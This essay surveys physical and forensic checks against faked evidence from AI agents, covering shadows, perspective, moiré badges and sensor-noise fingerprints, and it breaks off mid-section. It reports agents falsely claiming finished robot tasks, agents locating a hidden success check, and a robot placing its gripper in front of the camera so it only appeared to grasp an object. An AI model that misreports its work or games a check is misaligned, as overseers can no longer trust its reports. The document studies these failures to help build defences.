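# Physical checks that AI systems cannot cheaply fake

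## What a physical check is and what makes it hard to fake

A physical check tests whether the evidence for a claim about the physical world fits physical law, or fits the behaviour of one particular object or machine. For example, an analyst might compare the shadows in a photograph with the position of the lamp, or an engineer might time how long a distant device takes to respond to a query. Most known methods come from image forensics, cryptography and hardware security, and their designers mainly had human counterfeiters in mind. AI systems change the problem because they can easily produce convincing images and video, and because they increasingly operate machines and report on what the machines did.

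Suppose an AI agent controls a robot in a warehouse. The agent reports that it has moved a crate from one bay to another, and it attaches a short video of the crate in its new place. The operator is in another building and has no other evidence.

An agent's report that it finished a task is weak evidence that it did. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, control simulated robot arms through 30 tasks, and scored the outcomes separately from the agents' claims. Claude Code's claims to have finished were false 26.0% of the time, and Codex's were false 21.8% of the time. Claude Code claimed success in 82.1% of the episodes it failed, and Codex in 70.9%. *RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found false success claims on 24% to 39% of the subtasks that agents attempted, depending on the model. The figures in *CodeActionBench*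 (2026) are lower, between 15.0% and 34.2% of failed attempts, partly because some attempts ran out of budget before the agent reported anything. These rates have different denominators, so they can't be used to rank the agents, but none is close to zero.

Most of these false claims look like carelessness. In the 23 tasks that Bai and colleagues reviewed, Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without checking the scene again, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way. A fresh AI judge, shown only the final camera frames that the agent had already received, recognised the failure in 70.2% of cases for Claude Code and 80.9% for Codex. Genuine video would therefore settle most disputes about the crate, but the operator has the harder problem of establishing that the video is genuine.

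### Four ways a record can mislead

A video generator may have made the file. AI fakes already turn up in ordinary settings. *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery* (Small, 2026) reports that a courier in Austin, Texas, accepted an order, immediately marked it as delivered, and sent the customer an AI-generated picture of the food at the front door. The customer exposed the fake by posting it next to a photograph of his actual door, which looked nothing like the one in the picture.

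In sensor tampering, the camera and the scene are real, but someone alters what the camera reports or the file it leaves. *Noise-Coded Illumination For Forensic And Photometric Video Analysis* (Michael, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2018 press-conference clip. Someone sped up part of it, which made the journalist Jim Acosta seem to strike a White House staff member. An AI agent may also have access to the checking software. The survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes a study in which agents read object files that no physical robot could have read, and found a hidden success check within a single session. Such access is one reason some researchers want developers to harden sensors against the AI systems those sensors monitor.

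Staging means arranging the scene without tampering with the camera or the file. The standard example is in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes training agents on human judgments of short video clips. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object in the unaltered video. The researchers then drew thick white lines into the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

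The last possibility is that everything in the video happened, but earlier than the video suggests. Michael and colleagues filmed a mock television interview and then cut in an answer from an earlier sound check, so that an interviewee who had worried about fake political video seemed to recommend it.

A remedy for one of these may not work against the others. For example, software that looks for traces of a video generator can't identify a staged scene or an old file, because neither contains those traces.

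### Provers, verifiers and their errors

The prover makes a claim about the physical world, and the verifier must decide whether to believe it. *Virtual Proofs of Reality* (Rührmair, 2014) uses these terms for protocols that prove physical facts, such as an object's temperature, over a digital line without secret keys or trusted sensors at the prover's end. In the warehouse, the agent is the prover and the operator is the verifier.

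If the operator hands the job to software, possibly to another AI system, it matters where that software gets its information. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that use computers and robots, says that verification needs evidence of what occurred and an independently specified account of what should have occurred. It also warns that the verifier may depend on the same evidence as the system that acted. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) define "verifiable" to mean that people can check success and side effects using evidence outside the model's own narrative. They reviewed work up to August 2026 and found better evidence that agents had gained new ways to act than that anyone could verify the results.

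In a passive check, the verifier examines the evidence as it arrives and adds nothing to the scene. One example is *PIVOT* (2026), a method for detecting AI-generated video with sound. A language model receives a selection of physical laws and tables of quantities measured from the picture and soundtrack, then returns "support", "violate" or "uncertain" for each law. Michael and colleagues think relying only on what natural video looks like is "a losing strategy in the long term", because forgers can learn the same regularities from the same public data.

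In an active check the verifier first puts a signal, an object or a question into the scene. Qing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Moiré Video Authentication*, use a badge made of two layers of fine parallel lines, separated by a thin gap. Where the layers overlap, the eye sees broad bands called moiré fringes. When the badge or the camera moves sideways, the fringes slide across the badge by an amount that geometry fixes:

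Δφ = ± (2πg / (p·f)) · Δu

Here Δφ is the shift of the fringes, Δu is the movement of the badge across the image (after subtracting the effect of camera rotation), g is the gap between the layers, p is the spacing of the rear lines and f is the camera's focal length. The distance to the badge has dropped out, and g, p and f stay constant during a recording. The verifier therefore needs none of these values. It is enough to measure both movements in the video and compute how closely they follow each other, as a correlation between 0 and 1. (Qing and colleagues call their badge "passive" because it needs no power. The check is active in the sense used here, since somebody has to put the badge there.)

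Any such score involves a trade-off between false acceptances, which pass false claims, and false rejections, which fail true ones. Qing and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.87 for real videos, with a standard deviation of 0.14. For AI-generated videos, the average was 0.57 and the standard deviation 0.21, so the two groups overlap. If both followed bell curves, which is only roughly true because the score cannot exceed 1, a cut-off at 0.72 would reject about 14% of the real videos and accept about 24% of the generated ones. A higher cut-off would accept fewer generated videos but reject more real ones. The generated videos were a hard test because the researchers had hand-picked the best ones and manually corrected the tracking where it slipped.

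### Five sources of forging cost

The forging cost is the computation, time, equipment or access that someone needs to pass a check when the claim is false. It matters mainly relative to the cost of doing the job. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, the best-performing agent cost an average of $31.84 per attempt and completed about half of its subtasks. A check that someone can fool for a dollar gives little protection for those tasks.

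Five things can make a physical check harder to fake. Two, a large number of constraints and a short deadline, limit what the forger can compute. The other three limit the forger's knowledge, manufacturing ability, and money or energy.

A forger has to get many things right at once in a video, such as shadows, reflections, sound, and the way objects fall. Michael and colleagues call the set of all videos that an analyst cannot identify as untrustworthy the "plausible video manifold". Each further fact about the scene, such as the weather or who was absent, makes this set smaller, which helps the analyst even if the forger knows the same facts. The barrier is computational, but an accurate enough simulator satisfies all the constraints together, so the computation needed for each one doesn't simply add up.

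A secret works differently because computing power alone does not reveal a random number. For example, the verifier might know the random flicker that Michael and colleagues add to the lamps in a room. Computing power can still help an attacker if the secret is short enough to guess or leaves traces in the recordings. The secret can also be stolen, and Rührmair quotes the cryptographer Ron Rivest as saying that "calling a key 'secret' does not make it so".

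A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is an object whose behaviour depends on random variations in manufacturing that nobody, including the maker, can reproduce. The verifier tests the object with a set of inputs, records the responses privately, and gives the object to the prover. Later, the verifier asks the prover for the responses to some of those inputs. A forger can't make a copy of the object, but one who can predict its responses doesn't need a copy. Rührmair therefore has to assume that nobody can work out new responses, even from a large collection of known ones.

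A forger may be able to simulate an object accurately but too slowly to pass the check. Rührmair describes identification schemes in which the full description of the object is public and the prover may even have built it. The verifier relies on how quickly the answers come back. This barrier is computational, and it lasts as long as the real object is faster than the best simulator the forger can get.

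Finally, some evidence takes real resources to produce. To make an outside meter register the power draw of a large computation, an operator has to pay for the electricity, and a better algorithm does not reduce the reading that the meter must show. The reading proves that somebody used the energy, but not what they used it for.

### Proof, conjecture and the failure of present tools

"Hard to fake" can mean that someone has proved forgery impossible, that forgery would require a computation experts believe is hard, or that nobody has managed it with the tools available at the time. These claims deserve very different amounts of trust.

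Proofs are rare, and the clearest one comes from quantum mechanics, which rules out any machine that copies an unknown quantum state. Measuring such a state also generally disturbs it. One of Rührmair's protocols uses these facts to show that the prover has measured or irreversibly changed a series of quantum systems. Greater intelligence doesn't help a forger get around this limit. But the proof assumes that the equipment behaves ideally, and a forger can still look for places where it doesn't.

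More commonly, security rests on a conjecture. Another of Rührmair's protocols uses a piece of disordered material that scatters light in a very complicated way, and it is secure only if nobody can copy the material or simulate the scattering. Nobody has proved that this is impossible. Confidence comes from capable people having tried and failed, which is decent evidence that other people would fail too, but weaker evidence that an AI system would fail if it found better algorithms than they did.

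The moiré badge is one of the checks that current tools fail. Qing and colleagues first tried to generate fakes from text prompts alone. After 15 to 20 rounds of refining the prompts, none of the three video generators had produced fringes that the researchers' software could follow. The researchers then gave the generators a real first frame from each of 87 genuine recordings. This produced 321 videos, and they discarded 229 for obvious defects. The 0.57 average comes from the remaining 92, and the three generators scored almost the same.

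Another result from the same experiment seems more important for judging the check. To confirm that their software worked, the researchers built a virtual badge in Blender, a free 3D graphics program, and rendered videos of it by tracing the paths of light. These scored 0.99, higher than real cameras, so synthetic video already passes the correlation test. Qing and colleagues concede that future generators with full ray tracing could in principle reproduce the effect. This understates the risk from AI agents, since an agent that can run ordinary software is not limited to what a video generator has learned. A forger would still have to make the rest of the picture convincing, but that difficulty has little to do with moiré fringes.

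### Why a good check can produce mostly false alarms

Even a check with low error rates can mislead a verifier who forgets how rare fakes are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine records, and that 1 record in 100 is fake. Out of 10,000 records, the check flags 90 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 genuine records. Only about 15% of the 585 flagged records are fake, so a verifier who treats every flag as proof of fraud will be wrong about 85% of the time.

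The result depends heavily on the base rate, meaning the share of fakes among all records. If 26% of the records were fake, to borrow the rate of false completion claims that Bai and colleagues measured for Claude Code, the same check would flag 2,340 fakes and 370 genuine records, and about 86% of the flags would be correct. (A false claim is not the same thing as a forged record, so this only shows how far the answer can move.)

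A second check on the flagged records helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first. With the original base rate and the same error rates, it would flag 81 of the 90 fakes again and about 25 of the 495 genuine records, which raises the share of fakes among the flagged records from 15% to about 77%. Independence is hard to get. Two AI judges that watch the same video may well make the same mistake, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that judges built on vision-language models, which process both images and text, are biased towards declaring success.

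The arithmetic also holds only if the forger gets one try. If each fake has a 10% chance of passing and the tries are independent, a forger who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. A forger who can run the check in private may do better still by sending only a version that passes.

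## Lighting, shadows and perspective in images

Light travels in straight lines, and a camera turns straight lines in a scene into straight lines in the picture, provided the lens does not bend them. These two facts allow several passive checks that need only the image and a ruler. The rules are public, so a forger can know them as well as the analyst does. The checks' usefulness depends on whether image generators can follow the rules, and generators have become much better at this since researchers first measured it.

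### Vanishing points

Put the camera at the origin, looking along the Z axis, with focal length f. A point at (X, Y, Z) in the scene then appears in the picture at

x = fX / Z, y = fY / Z

Now take a straight line in the scene that starts at (X₀, Y₀, Z₀) and runs in the direction (a, b, c). A point t steps along it has the horizontal position f(X₀ + ta) / (Z₀ + tc). As t grows, the starting point matters less and less, and this value approaches fa/c. In the same way, the vertical position approaches fb/c. All lines with the same direction therefore run towards the same point in the picture, (fa/c, fb/c), wherever they start. This is their vanishing point, and it is why railway tracks seem to meet at the horizon. (If c is zero, the lines run parallel to the picture and stay parallel in it.)

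An analyst can check an image's perspective by picking edges that are parallel in the real room, such as the boards of a shelf, and extending them across the picture. Two of these lines locate the vanishing point, and a third should pass through it. The analyst has to be sure that the edges are parallel, which is safer to assume of factory-made shelves than of an old farmhouse.

### Finding a lamp from its shadows

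*Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections*, by Hany Farid, a Dartmouth College computer scientist who helped found digital image forensics, starts from the fact that a point on an object, its shadow and the light source all lie on one line, so they must also lie on one line in the picture. An analyst can draw a line from the shadow of a table's corner through the corner and extend it to the lamp, even when the lamp is outside the frame. The lamp is where the lines from two such pairs of points cross. A third pair tests the result, because its line should pass through the same place.

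Suppose a picture is 900 pixels wide and 700 high, with positions measured from the bottom left corner. The tip of a vase is at (300, 400) and the tip's shadow is at (200, 200), so the line through them is y = 2x − 200. The corner of a box is at (600, 500) and its shadow is at (700, 200), which gives the line y = −3x + 2300. The lines cross where 2x − 200 = −3x + 2300, at (500, 800), so the lamp is 100 pixels above the top edge of the picture.

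The top of a bottle in the same picture is at (450, 500). If the shadow of the top is at (400, 200), the line through the two points is y = 6x − 2200. It passes through the lamp at (500, 800), so the bottle is consistent with the vase and the box. If a forger had pasted the bottle in and put the shadow at (480, 200), the line would be y = −10x + 5000, which reaches the lamp's height at x = 420, 80 pixels to the left of the lamp. Misplacing one of the bottle's two points by 5 pixels would move the line by only 5 or 10 pixels at that height, so careless marking would not explain the gap.

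The same method works outdoors. The sun is so far away that its rays are practically parallel, so the lines meet at the vanishing point of the rays. If the light is behind the camera, the lines still meet at one point, but it lies beyond the shadows instead of beyond the objects.

### Reflections and shading

Reflections in a flat mirror obey nearly the same rule. The line that joins a point to its reflection is perpendicular to the mirror, so all such lines are parallel and share a vanishing point. The analyst matches corners with their reflections, draws the lines and checks whether they all meet at one point. People are bad at judging this by eye. Farid recalls that as a student he would look at the reflections of fellow passengers in a subway window, then turn round and never find them where he expected.

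Shading gives a looser constraint. The brightness of a matte surface depends on which way it faces, and for distant lights a good approximation is

B(n) = w₁h₁(n) + w₂h₂(n) + … + w₉h₉(n)

where n is the direction the surface faces, the h's are nine fixed patterns of light, and the w's are nine weights that describe the lighting of the scene. Farid, in *Photo forensics from lighting environments*, fits a 3D model to a face, which supplies n at every point, and then solves for the nine weights. Two people standing side by side should give roughly the same nine numbers.

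Farid found relatively large differences in lighting between neighbouring faces in pictures from diffusion models, the type of generator behind most current systems, though viewers could not always see these differences. Comparing the lighting on single generated faces with that on real ones also identified faces from diffusion models. It failed on faces from generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator, because their lighting was almost indistinguishable from that on real faces. The method is also slow, because fitting the 3D models can take manual work.

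### When a check is inconclusive

An image with only two usable shadows and no visible lamp passes automatically, because two lines in a picture nearly always cross somewhere. Soft shadows and round objects also cause trouble, since the analyst can't tell which point of the shadow belongs to which point of the object. Farid prefers sharp features such as the corner of a cube or the tip of a cone. The analyst must also correct lens distortion before drawing any lines and, in a room with several lamps, work out which lamp cast which shadow.

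Nearly parallel lines are a subtler problem, because a small error in either one moves their crossing point a long way. Two lines that start 300 pixels apart and lean towards each other by 1 degree cross about 17,000 pixels away. If one of them is off by half a degree, the crossing moves to about 11,500 or 34,000 pixels. Misplacing one end of a 300-pixel line by less than 3 pixels is enough to cause that half-degree error.

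These checks can give good reasons to reject a picture, but even a clear pass can't establish that it is genuine. Ordinary computer graphics software calculates its pictures from a 3D model of the scene, so, as Farid says, their shadows and reflections come out right. Staged scenes and old photographs pass too.

### What early image generators got wrong

In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) asked whether generated images break the rules of perspective often enough to be identified as generated. They collected 400,000 photographs of rooms and 125,000 of outdoor scenes, and used the image generator Kandinsky 3 to produce a counterpart to each from a caption. Drawing lines by hand on that many images was too slow, so they trained software to judge the geometry.

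The researchers first used an ordinary classifier, trained on pixels, to sort the pictures into real and generated. To remove the easy cases, they kept only the pictures for which its output was no better than a guess or clearly wrong. Three other classifiers then judged these pictures without access to the pixels. One received only the outlines of objects and shadows, another only straight line segments, and the third a map of how each part of the picture was oriented relative to the horizon and vanishing points.

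Sarkar and colleagues measured how often a classifier rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random photograph, where chance is 0.5. On pictures where the pixel classifier did no better than chance, the best geometric classifier scored 0.82 for rooms and 0.84 for outdoor scenes. The classifiers also worked on pictures from several generators that were not in their training data, including OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly, but not on those from DeepFloyd.

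This is good evidence that the geometry of generated pictures was different, but weaker evidence that it was wrong, because a classifier learns whatever separates the two groups. If Kandinsky tended to draw tidier rooms than people live in, a classifier would detect that from the line segments even if the pictures broke no geometric rule. But when the researchers checked the areas that had most influenced the classifiers, they found real mistakes, such as two chairs whose shadows came from different lamps.

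They also counted how often the three classifiers agreed on 19,588 difficult pictures of rooms from another generator, Stable Diffusion XL. All three recognised the same 53.7% of the fakes and missed the same 2.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have missed only about 0.6%. Lines and perspective largely measure the same thing, so most of the extra value came from adding shadows.

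### Turning a lamp on and off

Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?*, compared the output of newer models with real photographs. They put a floor lamp with a round bulb in a wide variety of indoor scenes and photographed each view with the lamp off and then on, which gave them about 1,000 pairs. They gave six image editing models one photograph from each pair and an instruction to switch the lamp on or off, and used the other photograph as the correct result.

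Comparing the pictures pixel by pixel would have been unfair, because a model may reasonably pick a brighter bulb or change the exposure of the whole picture. Call the photograph with the lamp off I_off, and the light that the lamp adds L, so that the true photograph with the lamp on is I_on = I_off + L. Küchler and colleagues treat an edit as physically correct if it has the form

I_edit = C·L + K·I_off

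where C allows for a different bulb and K for a different exposure, and neither varies across the picture. Dividing by I_off gives

I_edit / I_off = C·(I_on / I_off) + (K − C)

The ratio for the edit and the ratio for the real pair therefore differ only by a constant factor and a constant shift. To remove both, the researchers subtract the median from each ratio image and divide by its typical spread (the median absolute deviation). The intensity error is the average difference that remains, so an error of 1 means the edit is off by one typical spread on average. Their other measure, here called the fall-off error, compares how steeply the ratios change from pixel to pixel, leaving out the sharpest edges. It is meant to catch light that fades incorrectly across a surface.

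| Model | Lamp on: intensity error | Lamp on: fall-off error | Lamp off: intensity error | Lamp off: fall-off error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 0.813 | 1.641 | 0.769 | 1.651 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 0.882 | 1.641 | 0.871 | 1.652 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit (Alibaba) | 1.239 | 1.772 | 0.982 | 1.656 |
| Flux 2 Max (Black Forest Labs) | 1.571 | 1.710 | 1.303 | 1.691 |
| Flux 2 Dev (Black Forest Labs) | 1.747 | 1.775 | 2.136 | 1.797 |
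| GPT Image 1.5 (OpenAI) | 2.336 | 1.933 | 1.887 | 1.734 |

The table follows the researchers' ranking, in which the last two models tie. The scores leave out the worst fifth of each model's results, to exclude cases where the model misunderstood the task. When turning the lamp on, the best model's intensity error is about a third of the worst model's. The fall-off errors are much closer together. Qwen-Image-Edit, which anyone can download and run without a company monitoring its use, ranked third.

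Küchler and colleagues describe the best models as "remarkably consistent with real-world physics". In one picture, Nano Banana 2 gave a dove in flight a new shadow on the wall. But when Flux 2 Max turned off a lamp, it left the staircase shadows that the lamp had cast, and no model correctly handled a glass cabinet with glasses inside.

For all six models, the intensity error grew steadily from the areas the lamp lit brightly to those it barely reached. The researchers suggest that errors accumulate as light travels further and takes a more complicated route. The lamp's effect is also hardest to see in these dim areas, which may make the larger errors there difficult to use for spotting fakes.

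A bigger obstacle to using these errors as a check is that Küchler and colleagues could measure them only because they had the true photograph. A verifier has only the edited one, which can differ from what the lamp would really have done and still look entirely possible. The scores therefore do not give a false acceptance rate for any forensic test. Edited photographs are also generally hard to analyze, because most of the picture is genuine and the perspective of the room is already right.

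### Newer generators and video

The results are already a little dated. Küchler and colleagues did not test GPT Image 2.5, Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro, FLUX 3 or Midjourney V8.2, which *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists among the image generators available on 1 October 2026.

Tests that include newer models show that geometry can still go badly wrong when a model has to invent the whole scene. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) uses 801 difficult prompts with conditions that a grader can verify, such as water jets from different heights that must land in different places. Under strict scoring, a picture counts only if it meets every condition. On physical consistency, Nano Banana Pro scored 13.1%, GPT Image 2.5 scored 8.1% and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro scored 13.8%. On spatial reasoning, which includes perspective, they scored 11.2%, 18.4% and 9.9% respectively.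 Because the prompts were chosen to be hard, these figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary pictures contain errors.

Video from interactive world models, which generate a scene that responds to a user's controls, can contain shadows that are inconsistent with a single sun. In *WMEval*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six such models a sunlit outdoor table with everyday objects on it, then used software to infer the sun's direction from each object's shadow. The inferred directions differed by 59 to 98 degrees, depending on the model. Waypoint-1.5 had the steadiest shadows but the largest disagreement. Two directions picked at random differ by 90 degrees on average, so the software's own errors probably account for some of this. But if even half of the disagreement is real, a viewer could detect it by drawing a few lines on a single frame, though not by watching only for flickering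 shadows.

*WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested more than ten world models on reflections and shadows, among other things, and none reliably met all the criteria.

### Can software do the checking?

An operator with thousands of pictures to verify needs software, and the obvious candidate is a vision-language model trained on examples to recognise physical errors. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (Esfahani, Salem and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such a model learns the physics or only incidental patterns in how the examples were made.

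Researchers used graphics software to render 5,500 images from 500 groups of scenes. Each group had one correct image and ten with a deliberate error, such as a missing reflection, a floating object or a shadow pointing the wrong way. They trained three models on part of the set and asked them to name the error in the rest. The macro-F1 score balances missed errors against false alarms and gives each category equal weight. One model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, scored 64.0% on new scenes similar to those it was trained on, while people scored 82.0%.

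In the most revealing test, the researchers produced the same kinds of error by a different method. A wrong shadow, for example, can come from moving the light or from copying in a shadow from another rendering, and the model had seen only one of these in training. Its score fell to 40.8%, compared with 52.4% when the researchers changed the objects, materials and lighting instead. Much of what the model had learned was evidently about how the training errors were made, and a forger has no reason to make errors the same way.

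Shadow direction was especially hard to check. In an earlier trial, LLaVA detected every missing shadow but correctly labelled only 12% of shadows that pointed the wrong way, though it often detected that something was wrong, which is an easier task. On the final test, it also wrongly flagged about 14% of correct images, so most of its alarms would be false where fakes are rare.

The three models are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers reported the effect of unfamiliar errors only for LLaVA. Larger models might do better, but the available results are not encouraging. In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) showed models two versions of a real scene, one of which had an object and its shadow mirrored but the background unchanged. GPT-5 picked the correct version 54.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 63.0%, compared with 50% for guessing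 and 90.9% for people. Morita and colleagues also asked 19 open models to reason step by step, but this did not help.

Küchler and colleagues also asked models to pick the real photograph from a pair. When the other picture was from Flux 2 Max, which came fourth in their ranking, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the real one only 24.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 28.0%, both well below the 50% expected from guessing. Neither study tested the GPT-6 models.

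Morita and colleagues found a partial remedy using image generators. They removed the shadow from a scene, had a generator draw a new one, and had the vision-language model compare the result with the two candidates. The average score of the open models rose from 51.4% to 73.5%, and the best reached 89.6%. The generators could place shadows roughly correctly, even though the models judging them could not work out where the shadows should fall. Four generators drew the shadow in the correct direction, out of three (left, right or towards the viewer), between 61% and 80% of the time. That is far better than chance, but much too coarse to pass a check by an analyst with a ruler, who can notice an error of a few degrees.

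### Will generators learn the rules?

Farid turned to physics because of a 2004 forgery, according to Longreads' summary of a profile of him by Kupferschmidt (2026), *Deepfakes are everywhere. The godfather of digital forensics is fighting back*. Someone had combined two photographs to show the presidential candidate John Kerry beside the actress Jane Fonda at an anti-war protest, and Farid reasoned that the light on the two people should differ.

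He has since based his case for physical analysis on how generators work. They learn what pictures tend to look like without an explicit 3D model of the scene, so he expects them to make mistakes in anything that has to be consistent across the whole image. He also argues that these mistakes are hard to repair afterwards, even for a forger who knows about them, because shading depends on 3D shapes and most editing tools work in two dimensions. In 2023, Sarkar and colleagues similarly guessed that generators would need a new structure, not just more training data.

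The opposing argument is that developers can train a generator to follow any rule that an analyst can write down. *ControlVP* (2025) describes a tool that already does this for vanishing points. It corrects the perspective of generated buildings by giving a diffusion model their outlines and adding constraints that align the edges. Farid himself conceded that it "may just be a matter of time" before generators master perspective, and his example of a bad shadow at the time came from DALL-E 2, a model released in 2022. More recently, PYMNTS's *AI Deepfakes Challenge World's Top Digital Forensics Expert's Confidence*, a summary of a New York Times profile, reported that he had begun to doubt his ability to spot fakes.

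The opposing argument seems right about where this is heading. Küchler and colleagues' results strongly suggest that image models can learn to render lighting correctly, whether the improvement came from data, design or both. An AI agent can also use ordinary software instead of an image generator, as with the rendered moiré badge. In the *GenOlympiad* tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that drew the pictures, and scored 25.6% on physical consistency and 26.7% on spatial reasoning, well above the image generators. Its pictures were less attractive, so for now a forger who uses this method gets better geometry but loses some realism.

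Farid's methods remain useful against careless fakes, which are still common in late 2026, especially among videos with several objects. A failed check is still worth taking seriously, but a pass becomes weaker evidence of authenticity with each new generation of models.

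## Sensor noise as a camera's fingerprint

Each image sensor has its own tiny flaws, which leave a faint pattern in nearly every picture it takes. A verifier who has this pattern on file can test whether a picture came from that particular camera. Anyone can learn the rules of perspective, which are the same for every camera, but a forger who has never seen a camera's pictures has practically no chance of guessing its pattern. Jan Lukáš, Jessica Fridrich and Miroslav Goljan set out the method in *Digital camera identification from sensor pattern noise* (2006). According to the *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025*, the method dominated the field for years, but researchers are now re-evaluating how reliable it is on modern devices.

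### Why pixels differ

A sensor is a grid of millions of pixels, each of which turns light into electric charge. No factory can make them exactly alike, because their light-sensitive areas vary slightly and silicon is never perfectly uniform. Under the same light, one pixel may always read 0.5% too high and its neighbour 0.3% too low. Engineers call this variation photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. Fridrich's *Sensor Defects in Digital Image Forensic* gives a typical strength for a medium-grey picture that works out at about 0.7 of a brightness level on a scale from 0 to 255, which is much too faint to see.

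Shot noise occurs because light arrives as separate photons at random moments, so the number that a pixel catches varies even if the lamp and the sensor are perfect. A pixel that catches 10,000 photons on average will typically be off by about 100, or 1%. Shot noise can therefore be stronger than the fingerprint in any one picture, but it changes from picture to picture, while a pixel that is 0.5% too sensitive stays that way for years.

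The standard model of a picture is

Y = I + I·K + Θ

where Y is the recorded image, I is the ideal image that a flawless sensor would record, and K is the fingerprint, which has one small number for each pixel, such as +0.005. Θ is all the other noise, including shot noise. Because K multiplies I, the pattern is strongest in bright areas and disappears in completely black ones. It is also missing from overexposed areas, where the pixels have reached their maximum value.

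### Estimating the fingerprint

To estimate K, the analyst first has to remove the scene. Software smooths the picture with a denoising filter F and subtracts the result from the original, which leaves the noise residual:

W = Y − F(Y) = I·K + Ξ

Ξ contains the random noise, plus traces of edges and textures that the filter failed to separate from noise. The analyst then combines the residuals of d pictures from the same camera:

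K̂ = (I₁W₁ + I₂W₂ + … + I_dW_d) / (I₁² + I₂² + … + I_d²)

If the pictures are all equally bright, this is simply the average residual divided by the brightness. Otherwise, the brighter pictures count for more, since they carry more of the pattern. (Nobody knows the ideal image, so in practice the analyst uses the recorded or smoothed one.)

Suppose every picture has a brightness of 100. One pixel is 1% too sensitive, so it reads 1 level too high, and its neighbour is 1% too insensitive, so it reads 1 level too low. Suppose also that the other noise is typically 5 levels. In a single picture the two residuals might be −3 and +4, which would make the wrong pixel look like the sensitive one. Averaging d pictures leaves the pattern unchanged but divides the typical noise by the square root of d. If all the pixels in the sensor are like these two, the estimate improves as follows:

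| Pictures averaged | Pattern (levels) | Remaining noise (levels) | Correlation of estimate with true pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.97 |

The estimate doesn't have to be right at every pixel, because the test compares millions of pixels at once. Fridrich says that as few as 20 ordinary photographs can be enough, or about half as many photographs of a bright cloudy sky, which has no edges to interfere with the filtering.

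Averaging also preserves anything else the pictures have in common. Cameras of the same model process colour and compress files in the same way, which leaves similar patterns in pictures from different cameras. Analysts remove the regular patterns by subtracting the average of each row and column from the estimate. Irregular patterns can remain, and they have become the method's biggest problem.

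### Testing a picture

To test a new picture, the analyst calculates its residual W and correlates it with I·K̂, the pattern that the camera should have left in that picture. The software then slides one pattern across the other and repeats the calculation at every alignment. If the picture came from the camera, the correlation has a sharp peak at a single alignment. The usual score is the peak-to-correlation energy, or PCE:

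PCE = (correlation at the peak)² / (average squared correlation elsewhere)

The conventional threshold is 60, which means the peak must be about 7.7 (√60) times the typical correlation at other alignments. In a picture with four million pixels, unrelated noise typically produces a correlation of 0.0005 (1/√4,000,000), so a correlation of about 0.004 is enough for a match.

*Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Filler, 2009) tested identification by sensor noise on 1,024,050 Flickr images from 6,896 cameras of 150 models. With the threshold at 60, the test rejected the right camera 2.4% of the time and accepted a wrong one 0.0024% of the time, or about once in 42,000 comparisons.

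That is very good when there is one suspect camera, but a search through a database of a million cameras would still turn up about 24 wrong ones for each picture. Most of the false acceptances probably had some cause other than chance, such as patterns that cameras share or photographs filed under the wrong owner. If unrelated noise followed the bell curve that Fridrich assumes, a four-megapixel picture would reach a score of 60 by chance only about once in 50 million comparisons, even allowing for every alignment. The observed rate was roughly a thousand times higher.

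Moderate editing rarely defeats the fingerprint test. In a trial Fridrich reports, researchers randomly cropped, shrank by up to half and compressed 720 photographs that one Canon camera had taken over four years. The test missed two, both highly textured, and rejected all 915 pictures from more than 100 other cameras.

### What a match proves

A match is strong evidence that a particular sensor recorded the picture, as long as nobody has imitated the sensor's fingerprint, but it does not show that the scene was genuine. If the robot in the warehouse put an empty crate in the right bay and photographed it, the picture would match the robot's camera. A photograph taken with that camera of a picture on a screen would match too.

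An ordinary fingerprint match doesn't show when a picture was taken, but other sensor defects can help date it. Sensors acquire permanently faulty pixels over the years, mainly because of cosmic rays. Fridrich describes how an analyst can use these faults to estimate a picture's date, given other pictures of known date from the same camera. This could expose an old photograph presented as new, but only if enough new faults appeared between its true date and its claimed one.

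A picture that matches the fingerprint as a whole may still contain a forged part, so Fridrich and colleagues also run the test on small blocks, typically 128 by 128 pixels, and look for places where the fingerprint is missing. In one example, they used Photoshop to cover a girl with pieces of the house behind her. The software found the altered area even after they had compressed the picture or shrunk it to 60% of its size. But this method can't detect an edit that leaves the noise in place, such as Fridrich's example of recolouring a stain to look like blood.

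### Phones and stabilised video

The 2009 test used cameras that did much less processing than modern phones do. These phones combine several exposures, merge neighbouring pixels and alter the result with AI before saving it. In *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness* (2020), Iuliani, Fontani and Piva repeated the test on more than 33,000 Flickr images from 45 phone models and 25 camera models. They compared each fingerprint with pictures from other devices of the same model, using the usual threshold of 60.

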